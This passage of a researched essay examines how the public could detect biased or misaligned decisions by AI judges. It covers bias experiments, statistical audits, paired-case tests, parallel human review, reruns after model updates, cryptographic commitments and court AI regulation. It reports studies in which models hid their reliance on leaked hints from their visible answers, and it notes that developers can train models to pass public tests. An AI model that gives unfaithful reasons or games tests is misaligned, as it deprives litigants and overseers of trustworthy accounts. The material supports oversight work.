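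Neither Bigman's team nor Bonezzi and Ostinelli tested this kind of case, so it is hard to predict from the existing experiments how people would react. Bigman's explanation suggests that the difference between human and machine might shrink, because a human judge who is equally harsh to everyone doesn't seem prejudiced either. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's suggests that the machine would keep its advantage, because people would still see it as applying the rules blindly.

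*People see more of their biases in algorithms* reports that participants more readily saw the influence of irrelevant attributes, such as race, in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. There was no such difference for relevant attributes, such as user reviews. An AI judge could give far too much weight to a tenant's lack of written proof that she requested repairs. Because such proof is relevant to her case, this error may not arouse the suspicion that considering her ethnicity would.

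### An experiment on a uniform shift

A direct test could use 20 short eviction files and a statute that lets tenants withhold rent for serious disrepair. The statute would clearly require eviction in ten of them. In eight others, the landlord admits that the heating was broken, but the tenant reported it by phone and has nothing in writing. These eight tenants would be split evenly between two ethnic groups.

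Each participant would see one of three sets of rulings. In the correct set, the court evicts the ten tenants it must evict under the statute. In the group-disparity set, it also wrongly evicts the four tenants from one group who have no written proof, but not the four similar tenants from the other group. In the uniform-shift set, it also wrongly evicts four tenants, two from each group. Both faulty sets contain four mistakes, so any difference in people's reactions to them would come from how the mistakes are distributed between the groups.

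Half the participants would read that human judges had made the rulings, and half that an AI had. Within each half, some would also read that the decision-maker had a reputation for impartiality. This would separate the effect of the reputation from the effect of being a machine, since human judges can have one too. The design has 12 groups. Researchers would first ask participants how much they trusted their local courts, because people who distrust judges may be the most willing to believe that a machine is impartial.

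Participants would then say whether the rulings followed the statute, whether the evicted tenants deserved to lose and how angry they were. Let *H* be the share of people who say that the human judges broke the statute, and *A* the share who say this about the AI. The extent to which the AI label hides a uniform shift is

(*H*<sub>shift</sub> − *H*<sub>correct</sub>) − (*A*<sub>shift</sub> − *A*<sub>correct</sub>).

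Subtracting the answers about correct rulings removes any general tendency to suspect humans or machines. Suppose 50 per cent of people object to the human judges' shifted rulings and 10 per cent to their correct ones, while 45 per cent object to the AI's shifted rulings and 20 per cent to its correct ones. The difference is 40 percentage points for the judges and 25 for the AI, which leaves a gap of 15 points. People object to the AI's shifted rulings almost as often as to the judges', but more of their objections to the AI are false alarms, and fewer people detect the real problem.

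If the label changed people's anger by as little as it did in the British study of hiring, researchers would need about 460 people per group, or roughly 5,500 altogether, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

To test whether bias lasts longer, the researchers could run the experiment in rounds. In each round, ten participants would receive a new batch of rulings, and each could give up part of their payment to request a review. Once three had done so, the researchers would correct the fault. The number of rounds before the correction would measure how long the bias lasted, and the paid requests would show whether people who say they object are willing to act.

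Another version would replace the files with the total number of evictions in each ethnic group, which a court is more likely to publish. The group disparity would still be visible, but the uniform shift would appear only as more evictions in every group. If participants missed the uniform shift as often when they thought human judges had decided the cases as when they thought an AI had, the obstacle would be a lack of information, and damaging the AI's reputation would do little to help them find the mistake.

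## How the public could detect misaligned decisions

A single ruling can't show that an AI judge's values have shifted. If the system has begun to evict 70 per cent of tenants instead of 60, a tenant who loses can't tell whether hers is one of the extra evictions or one that any court would have ordered. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out that some properties of a decision rule, such as whether it discriminates, are visible only across many people. People who check their own cases also have little reason to report an error in their favour.

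Somebody therefore has to compare cases, and there are four main ways to do so: analyzing statistics on published judgments, testing pairs of cases that differ in one fact, having humans also decide a random sample of cases, and rerunning old cases after the model changes.

### Statistics on published judgments

The simplest comparison is between eviction rates before and after a court introduces AI. Rates vary by chance, so researchers need enough cases to tell a real shift from an accidental one. The number they need in each group is

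*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two eviction rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. For a rise from 60 to 70 per cent, the expression in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* is 7.84 × 45, or about 353.

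| Shift in the eviction rate | Cases needed in each group | Extra evictions per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 353 | 1,000 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 | 500 |
| 60% to 62% | about 9,300 | 200 |
| 60% to 61% | about 37,500 | 100 |

In a country with 10,000 eviction cases a year, researchers would need almost a year of cases from before the change and almost a year from after it to detect a shift of two percentage points. Detecting a one-point shift would take nearly four years of cases on each side, and the court might have replaced the model by then.

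Even a large sample can't show why the rate changed. A recession, for example, might bring more tenants without a defence to court. Researchers who study human judges can often avoid this problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, used this near-random assignment to analyse 5 million Indian criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The records didn't include religion or gender, so they trained a program to infer both from names with more than 97 per cent accuracy. They then compared similar defendants who faced the same charge in the same court and month but had different judges.

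On average, judges did not favour defendants of their own gender or religion, or those who shared their last name. The data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.6 percentage points, whereas similar studies in other countries had typically found 5 to 20. But the method only compares judges with one another, so, as Ash and colleagues acknowledge, it would not detect unfair treatment of Muslims if Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally unfair to them.

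This limitation is more serious for AI. If one system decides every eviction in the country, there is no other judge to compare it with. A government could preserve a comparison by introducing the system in randomly chosen courts first.

Judgments also leave out much of what happened. Posner and Saran note that published opinions don't include the factual record, and that most disputes end without a published opinion. If an AI ignores evidence that a tenant phoned about the heating, and its judgment doesn't mention the calls, a researcher who reads only the judgment will find nothing wrong.

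### Paired cases that differ in one fact

A tester can also give the system two versions of a file that differ in one fact, such as the tenant's ethnicity. If that fact is legally irrelevant, the outcome should be the same.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *LLMs on Trial*. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by rewriting the passages that stated particular facts. The changes covered 65 factors, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The researchers removed cases in which a factor could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen language models then sentenced the defendants in the different versions, with each version in a separate query so that the model couldn't compare them.

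In the main test, which set the models' randomness to the minimum, changing one of these factors altered the outcome in more than 15 per cent of documents on average. Fourteen of 15 models showed more biases than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received lighter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive heavier ones. Earlier studies found the same patterns among human judges.

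Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the figures may not apply to current systems. For example, sympathy did not affect GPT-5's decisions in the car-accident experiment, although that is only one kind of bias.

Some of the changes in outcome may also be noise. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some models answered the same legal question inconsistently in up to half of queries, even at the lowest randomness setting. A tester should therefore run each version several times and look for differences larger than the model's ordinary variation.

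Changing only irrelevant facts won't reveal an error that affects everyone. If the AI wrongly evicts tenants of every ethnicity, both versions of each file end in eviction, so comparing them shows no problem. To find such errors, testers also have to change facts that should matter. For example, the heating might work in one version, while in the other the landlord admits it was broken all winter. An AI that evicts the tenant in both has failed to apply the disrepair rule. The same approach would have exposed GPT-4.1's mistake in the car-accident case.

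Testers need permission to send the system thousands of queries, and test cases that its developers haven't seen. To check whether GPT-5 had already seen their test materials, Posner and Saran asked it to identify the source. It couldn't, and more than once wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Once test cases become public, a developer can train a model to pass them, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

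### Parallel human decisions

A parallel human decision is a second decision on a sampled case, made by people who have not seen the AI's answer. The war-crimes experiment came close to this, since judges, students and GPT-4o each decided the same appeal separately. In a working court, the cases would have to be real and randomly selected, because a court that chose them itself could choose easy ones.

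Members of the public who check a decision must judge the case before they see the AI's answer, because a fluent argument may persuade them. Liu and Li fear that this kind of persuasion happens in Shenzhen. The reviewers also need the whole case file, rather than the AI's summary, and a recording of any hearing.

Suppose a panel reviews a sample of 400 eviction cases that the AI has decided. In 50 of them the AI evicted the tenant and the panel would not have, and in 10 the panel would have evicted and the AI did not. They disagree in 15 per cent of cases, but the direction of the disagreements is more informative than the total. If the disagreements were random, about 30 would go each way, so a split of 50 to 10 almost certainly means that the AI is harsher on tenants than the panel.

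The total is hard to interpret without knowing how often people disagree with one another. In one version of the car-accident case, 54 per cent of the federal judges reached the answer the experimenters considered correct. A court could measure human disagreement by giving some of the sampled cases to two panels. If the panels also disagree with each other in 15 per cent of cases, the AI's 15 per cent is unremarkable, though a lopsided split in the AI's disagreements would still need an explanation.

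Cost is the main obstacle. The judges in the car-accident experiment had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and Posner and Saran warn that their performance may not reflect how judges decide real cases. A court that saved money by giving its panels little time or help would have the same problem. Even a careful panel can't reveal a mistake that its members share with the AI.

### Reruns after a model update

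A court can keep a fixed set of old cases and run them through the system again whenever something changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this automatically after a change to the model, its instructions, the ranking of search results or the documents it searches. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the result:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

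Here *g*(*x*) is the outcome that a version of the system gives for case *x*, so *D* is the share of cases in which the old and new versions give different outcomes.

Both versions decide the same files, so a change in the mix of cases can't distort the comparison, and researchers need far fewer cases. Suppose an update changes 3 per cent of cases from refusals to evictions and 1 per cent from evictions to refusals. The two versions then disagree on 4 per cent of cases (*D*), and the eviction rate rises by two percentage points. By the standard formula for paired samples, about 780 old cases would be enough to detect that rise. If each version decided different cases, researchers would need about 9,300 for each.

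Real updates can cause much larger changes. In the car-accident case, GPT-4o reached the expected answer 90 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.1 did so only half the time. A court that upgraded without a rerun might have assumed that the newer model was at least as good.

A provider may change a model without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers gave several of Anthropic's models the same programming tasks. One model's code passed every test on the first day and failed a safety test on the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change, though random variation could also explain it. Either way, a court that rents its model from a company should repeat the test on a schedule as well as after official updates.

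*RADE* points out that a changed outcome isn't necessarily a fault, because the new version may have corrected an old mistake. Someone has to read the cases that changed. A rerun also compares the system only with an earlier version of itself, so *D* will be zero if both versions ignore the disrepair rule.

### Choosing a yardstick

Most of these tests can show that two sets of decisions differ, but somebody still has to say which is better. Courts would naturally compare the AI with their own judges, but that comparison is little use to people who want an AI because they distrust those judges.

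Suppose the tenant's local judge hears 100 cases and wrongly evicts 20 tenants. An AI with exactly the same bias would agree with him in all 100 cases, while one that made no mistakes would agree in only 80. Scoring the two by their agreement with the judge would therefore rank the biased one higher.

Hu and colleagues found some evidence of this. The closer a model's prison sentences were to those real judges had imposed, the more biases it tended to show. They think models that learn the patterns in judges' decisions also learn the judges' prejudices. But the finding is a correlation across a small number of models, and none of them matched the judges very closely. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

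When a statute gives a clear answer, it is a better standard than a judge's opinion for checking an AI's decisions. If the statute bars eviction when the heating is broken, and the landlord admits that it was, people can see that an eviction order is wrong without trusting a judge. Testers could build a large set of such cases and publish them after the test, so that landlords and tenants could check the answers themselves.

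But the statute helps less in doubtful cases. Posner and Saran quote a judge who chose Kansas law when the experimenters' answer was Nebraska, where both parties lived. The judge reasoned that the accident, the car rental and the plaintiff's medical treatment all happened in Kansas, and that the shared home state "seems trivial" by comparison. South Dakota's flexible standard arguably allows that conclusion. Posner and Saran leave open whether an AI should be measured against the formal law or the practice of experienced judges, and formalists and realists would disagree on this.

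A panel of appeal judges could decide the doubtful cases. Its members have to persuade one another, and they can come from a region where nobody knows the parties. This should reduce local favouritism, but it would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the whole judiciary.

Randomly chosen citizens have no career in the courts to protect, and their decisions would be better evidence of what the public would endorse than judges' decisions. But these citizens may also misunderstand the law, share a majority's prejudice against a minority, or reject a statute that an elected legislature passed. No published study appears to have compared an AI judge's decisions with those of a lay panel.

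These yardsticks measure different things and should not be combined into one score. If the AI departs from the statute in clear cases, the court should correct it. If it follows the statute but lay panels keep objecting, the legislature should hear about the objections.

Whoever chooses the yardstick gains power. A court that has paid for a system has a reason to pick a test that the system will pass, and a government that wants more evictions could appoint panel members who agree. Posner and Saran doubt that politicians or voters would tolerate a machine judge they couldn't influence through appointments. If they are right, the fights over judicial appointments may move to the panels. One possible compromise is to publish the results for every yardstick and let tenants' and landlords' organisations each reject some panel members, as parties to an arbitration can object to an arbitrator.

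### Why appeal figures mislead

Courts already count appeals, but the number depends on how many wronged people complain as well as on the quality of the decisions. A court that introduced AI might present a fall in appeals as proof of better decisions even if wronged people had only become less likely to complain.

Suppose human judges made 500 wrong decisions a year, and the people wronged appealed in 40 per cent of those cases, or 200. The AI also makes 500 wrong decisions, but because people trust it more, those wronged appeal in only 20 per cent of cases. Their appeals fall to 100, although the number of wrong decisions is the same. If the AI made 1,000 wrong decisions, there would be 200 such appeals, as many as under the human judges.

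The success rate of appeals would not show the problem either. Suppose 200 people who had wrongly lost and 300 who had rightly lost used to appeal, and trust halves both numbers. If the appeal court always decides correctly, 200 of 500 appeals succeeded before and 100 of 250 succeed now, which is 40 per cent in both cases.

Under the AI, 400 people a year would wrongly lose their cases and never appeal. A court can find such cases only by reviewing decisions that nobody has challenged, for instance by including them in the random sample of cases that humans decide in parallel.

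### What an AI's written reasons reveal

A judge has to give reasons for a decision, and a language model can write them for every case. But recent research suggests that a model's stated reasons often don't accurately describe how it reached its decision, so people can't rely on them to find out which values it applied.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. Reasoning models write a long working text before their visible answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the visible answer. Another 32.4 per cent had such words in both, and 11.8 per cent had them in neither.

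Models mentioned the hint only in their working text in between 19.6 and 94.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models often cited it openly, but when it was leaked information, they usually left their reliance on it out of the answer.

A published judgment is like the answer a model shows its user. An AI judge's working text might discuss a tenant's previous evictions at length while its judgment cites only the lease. Access to the working text would help the public detect such influences, but in about one case in eight it would show no sign of the influence either.

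These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, and he reports elsewhere that the choice of method can change the result by up to 30 percentage points. Exam questions are also much simpler than lawsuits. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it may in a difficult case. But it also cites work showing that models can keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer.

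*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a further objection, that reasons can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, a model first reasoned that a coin could not travel along a sea of mercury because it would probably sink. After a professor's hint, it reasoned that the flowing mercury would carry the coin. The new steps may be how the model reached its new answer, even though they don't mention the professor. But a litigant needs to know about the cause that the reasoning left out.

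Human judges' reasons have the same weakness. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but Posner and Saran report that no judge mentioned it in a written explanation. In Shenzhen, the judge decides first and the model then writes the reasons, so they can't be a record of how the judge decided.

With an AI, though, people can test the reasons it gives. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change whichever fact a model cited as decisive and check whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the AI's stated reason for evicting the tenant is that she had no written proof of her repair requests, a tester can add a letter to the file and run the case again. If the AI still evicts her and gives a new reason, the first was probably not the real one.

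### Access to judgments

Statistical tests depend on published judgments, and China has cut the number it publishes. Courts uploaded 19.2 million documents to the official China Judgments Online website in 2020, but only 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. Publication has since partly recovered, to almost 11 million in 2025, up 13.3 per cent on the year before, according to *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026).

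The Supreme People's Court has defended the restrictions, arguing (in Pekingnology's translation) that employers have repeatedly turned down job applicants after finding their labour disputes online, and that companies have had trouble getting loans. A tenant might have similar trouble finding another home if landlords could look up her eviction. Removing litigants' names would protect her and leave researchers most of what they need.

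Missing judgments are a serious problem if courts publish some outcomes less often than others. Suppose an AI orders evictions in 7,000 of 10,000 cases, and the courts publish every refusal to evict but only half of the evictions. The public record then contains 3,500 evictions and 3,000 refusals, an eviction rate of 54 per cent. If the rate was 60 per cent when the courts published every judgment, it would appear to have fallen when it had actually risen to 70 per cent.

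Researchers can estimate how many judgments a court has left unpublished. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, explain that each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in order through the year. If a division has published 400 judgments and the highest case number among them is 1,000, it probably handled about 1,000 cases and published 40 per cent of them. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same method to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. When Wu and Yang compared their estimates with known totals, the typical error was 4.1 per cent for criminal cases and 9.5 per cent for civil and administrative ones.

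By this method, courts published about 68 per cent of criminal cases from 2013 to 2018 but only 40 per cent of civil ones, the category that includes rent disputes. The estimate depends on visible case numbers, which some courts had begun to remove along with judges' names. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). The Supreme People's Court has a fuller database of judgments, but only court staff can use it.

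France publishes court decisions but restricts how people may analyse them. Its 2019 justice reform guarantees free online access to judgments, as Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* explains. The reform also bans reusing judges' or clerks' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, punishable by up to five years in prison. One trigger was a machine-learning study that found large differences between judges in asylum cases. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) objects that the ban also covers traditional legal scholarship about individual judges.

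The French ban, as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*, protects people, so it would probably allow statistics about an AI system. But it would prevent the tenant from finding out whether the AI treats tenants better than her own judge does, because that would require analyzing his record.

More openness is possible. Ash and colleagues collected 77 million Indian case records from a government website and released them without names for other researchers to use.

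### What cryptographic commitments can prove

Even with full access to judgments and a good standard for evaluating them, the public might wonder whether the tested system is the one that decides real cases. A court could use a carefully tested model in public and a different one for a favoured landlord, or change the model's instructions after an audit.

Kroll and colleagues describe a tool that would make this detectable, the cryptographic commitment, which works like a document in a sealed envelope. A program turns a file of any size into a short code, which the court publishes, and a secret key, which it keeps. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. When the court later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and it is practically impossible to produce a different file that matches.

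A court could use commitments in three steps:

1. Before the system hears any cases, the court publishes a commitment to the model, its instructions and the documents it searches, in a place that fixes the date, such as an official gazette.
2. For each case, it publishes commitments to the file that the system received and the decision it gave.
3. An auditor later obtains the keys for a sample of cases, checks that the files match the commitments, and runs the cases again to see whether the same decisions result.

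This would show, without publishing anyone's private papers, that the court fixed the rule before it knew who the parties were and applied it to every sampled case. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a court keep its system secret while proving that the system has a particular property, such as not using a party's ethnicity.

This approach has practical difficulties. The decisions must be reproducible, so the court also has to commit to any random numbers the model uses, and some models give varying outputs even when randomness is set to the minimum. A court that rents a model over the internet doesn't hold the model file, so the company would need to make the commitment. A court could also refuse to hand over a key, in which case Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish it and assume the worst about the missing file.

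Commitments can also make the other tests more credible. A human panel could publish a commitment to its decisions before the court reveals the AI's, so that neither could adjust its decisions to fit the other's.

But Kroll and colleagues stress that consistent use of a rule doesn't make the rule good. A system that wrongly ignored every unrecorded repair request could pass the audit in every case.

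## Which legal rules make detection possible

Most of these tests need judgments, case files or a working copy of the system, which a court or its supplier may refuse to hand over unless a law requires it. To be useful to the tenant, the law should require that she be told the court used AI, that outsiders have access to the system or its test results, that a human can overturn the decision, and that someone is answerable for mistakes. The EU's AI Act partly meets each of these requirements, but its main rules for courts don't apply yet.

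### The EU AI Act and courts

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. It also includes similar AI in out-of-court dispute resolution. A system that drafts the tenant's judgment would therefore be high-risk, as would an AI arbitrator.

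The Act's preamble leaves out purely ancillary tasks that don't affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. That line can be hard to draw. Allocating cases looks like administrative work, but it could put a tenant before a judge who lets out property. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Building Trust in AI through Justice* reports a warning from Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, that allocation software could send cases against businesses to pro-business judges.

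A further exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only improve finished human work or prepare material for a human assessment. It doesn't cover systems that profile people. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies. A company that sells a precedent search tool could argue that searching is only preparation, but the tenant may lose her home if the search misses the ruling on broken heating.

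The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably doesn't cover Estonia's payment orders, and probably wouldn't have covered e-Court's program, although these two systems came closest to working without a judge.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. Systems meant for public authorities that are already in use by then must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly. Systems that private arbitration services launch before 2 December 2027 can stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Lawyers may well argue over whether a new language model counts as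 a significant change.

### Notice that a court used AI

From December 2027, anyone who uses a listed high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. The tenant would learn that AI had drafted the judgment in her case, but not that an exempt tool had chosen the precedents.

India may go further. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on 3 June, would require courts to tell the parties whenever an AI tool "materially assists" in handling their case in a way that may affect the proceedings. The duty would cover every permitted use, including scheduling and legal research.

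These rules are not in force. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline for public comments from 20 June to 15 July, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called them a draft on 24 November. Even if they are adopted, each High Court would choose its own starting date. Meanwhile, the Kerala High Court has made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, Jagran reports.

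The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems recommends that courts tell people about any AI processing of their case and let them object, so that a court hears the case directly. The charter isn't binding, but the Council's 2024 convention on AI requires the states that ratify it to give people affected by some AI systems enough information to contest decisions.

A duty to give notice does little about judges who use a chatbot privately. In a 2023 UNESCO survey cited by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, up to 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9 per cent of those users had received guidance on using it responsibly. Courts may also read words such as "materially" narrowly if they fear that disclosure would reduce their public acceptance.

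### Access to the system and its test results

In the American case *State v. Loomis*, the defendant knew that software had assessed him but couldn't examine it. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge referred to scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see his scores and check the answers behind them, but the company kept secret how it weighted those answers.

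Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the inputs and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every score to come with a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies suggest they overrate the risk of minority offenders.

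The warning may make judges more careful, but it doesn't show them whether a given score is wrong or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a problem in the case.

Journalists learned more from public records, without seeing the formula. ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in a Florida county with what they did afterwards. COMPAS was "nearly twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants" as high-risk, in the words of the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both claims can be true when reoffending rates differ between groups, so the records let the public debate which standard of fairness to use but didn't settle the question.

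The AI Act gives the public much less than those records did. Courts will have to register their high-risk systems in a public EU database, with a summary of an impact assessment. The court writes this assessment itself, describing how it will use the system, whom it might harm and how people will supervise it. The supplier also checks its own product against the Act's requirements. Neither the court nor the supplier has to publish the share of tenants the system evicts or let researchers run test cases.

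The 2026 amendment also reduced the information the database will contain about exempt systems. A supplier must still register such a system and name the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to enter a summary of why the exemption applies. It must keep its reasoning on file, and national authorities can ask for it. The European Union presented the change as a way to cut costs, but it also makes wrongly claimed exemptions harder for the public to spot.

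Another article of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that harms them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not this article, so the right probably has little effect before December 2027. Even then, the explanation will cover only the tenant's own case.

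The amendment does let courts in the EU use sensitive data, such as litigants' ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could lead to discrimination. Courts don't have to run such a test, and those that do may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside researcher therefore couldn't repeat a test in which a court had found no bias in its own system.

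Under India's draft, each court would keep a register of its AI systems, their suppliers, their audits and any incidents, and each High Court would publish a yearly report summarising audit results. Audits would take place at least once a year. But the Supreme Court of India wants them done "in-house", and the draft forbids sharing source code or datasets with a third party for an audit outside the court's premises. This may still allow an outside expert to do the audit on the premises. The Council of Europe's charter goes further and recommends that authorities allow external audits.

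### What a judge's signature is worth

Most official rules rely on a human judge to catch the AI's mistakes. The AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can override them and stay alert to the risk of trusting them too much. Under UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts and China's official rules, AI should assist judges rather than replace them. India's draft would prohibit courts from reaching any outcome through AI alone.

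Albright's research on bail in Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can shape a decision that legally belongs to the judge. Judges there received recommendations in some cases but not in others, so she could separate the recommendation's effect from that of the underlying risk score. She found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions for borderline defendants by 50 per cent. If judges would otherwise have been lenient to 30 of 100 such defendants, the recommendation would raise that to about 45.

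This influence isn't necessarily bad, and many of those defendants were presumably glad of it, but it means that whoever sets the threshold for a lenient recommendation influences who goes to jail. In an earlier paper on the same reform, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

Defenders of human review reply that people also catch real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Many of them apparently used other information they had about the family.

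*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. The study measured how accurately they predicted misconduct before trial, not whether they applied the law correctly.

Both results can fit one simple calculation. Let *e* be the share of AI decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

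*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the AI gets 1,000 of 10,000 eviction cases wrong. A judge who corrects 30 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions fixes 300 cases but adds 450 new mistakes, which leaves 1,150. If he wrongly overturned only 2 per cent, 880 mistakes would remain and his review would be worth having.

A signature doesn't provide enough information for this calculation, so a court would have to keep the AI's draft with the final judgment, and someone would have to check a sample of the changes against the law. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can take longer. Judges could also record a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation, which would show how often the recommendation changes their minds.

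Under India's draft, officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but they can skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. This leaves a gap, because a busy judge might give caseload as the reason.

### The right to a human decision

Some lawyers want people to have a right to a human judge, not just to human review of an AI's decision. *The AI Judge*, an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he thinks statistical systems can't supply such reasons, even if they are accurate on average, because their outputs reflect correlations rather than the particular case.

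On this view, Shenzhen's practice is doubtful even though a judge decides who wins, because a language model writes the reasons. Someone who cares only about who makes the decision would accept the practice. A right to a human decision therefore needs to specify which part of the work a human must do.

De Oliveira's argument is strongest on responsibility. The tenant can ask a higher court why the judge disbelieved her, and a judge with no answer would be embarrassed. The argument is weaker on the quality of the reasons, because current models give reasons based on the facts of each case. Those may not be the reasons that led to the decision, but the same is true of the reasons human judges give.

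EU data protection law lets people refuse a decision with legal effects if it rests solely on automated processing, but a state may allow such decisions by law if it adds suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a ruling signed by a judge might still count as automated if judges nearly always follow the AI.

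Critics reply that a right to a human decision protects people little when the human is corrupt or biased. It would guarantee the tenant a hearing before the judge she wants to avoid. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that the law should guarantee a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. That would suit the tenant if someone she trusts had checked the calibration.

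Letting a biased judge correct an AI's decisions can also make the remaining errors more one-sided. Suppose 800 of the AI's 1,000 mistakes hurt tenants and 200 hurt landlords. A judge who favours landlords corrects 180 of the mistakes that hurt landlords but only 80 of those that hurt tenants. The total falls to 740, so the court can report that human review works. But 720 of those 740 mistakes hurt tenants, which raises their share from 80 to 97 per cent.

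The right still has some value despite this reply, but it matters which human does the review. A law could guarantee review by a judge picked at random from another district, who is less likely to know the landlord.

### Who answers for an AI-written ruling

In August 2026 a US federal court ruled that a litigant can't sue a judge for letting AI decide his case. T. Matthew Phillips claimed that Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada, had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" in his family-court case. Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, represented himself (Yona, *No Can Sue*).

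American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought isn't a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed and dismissed the case on 12 August. In her order, quoted by the law professor Eugene Volokh in Reason, she called issuing a ruling "clearly a normal judicial function". The dispute also concerned a case pending before Parlade. Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI, because the answer wouldn't have changed the outcome.

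Immunity has a good purpose, because without it every losing party could sue, and judges might rule for whoever seemed most likely to sue. Volokh points out that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge. Navarro's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns the judge, not the company that supplied the AI.

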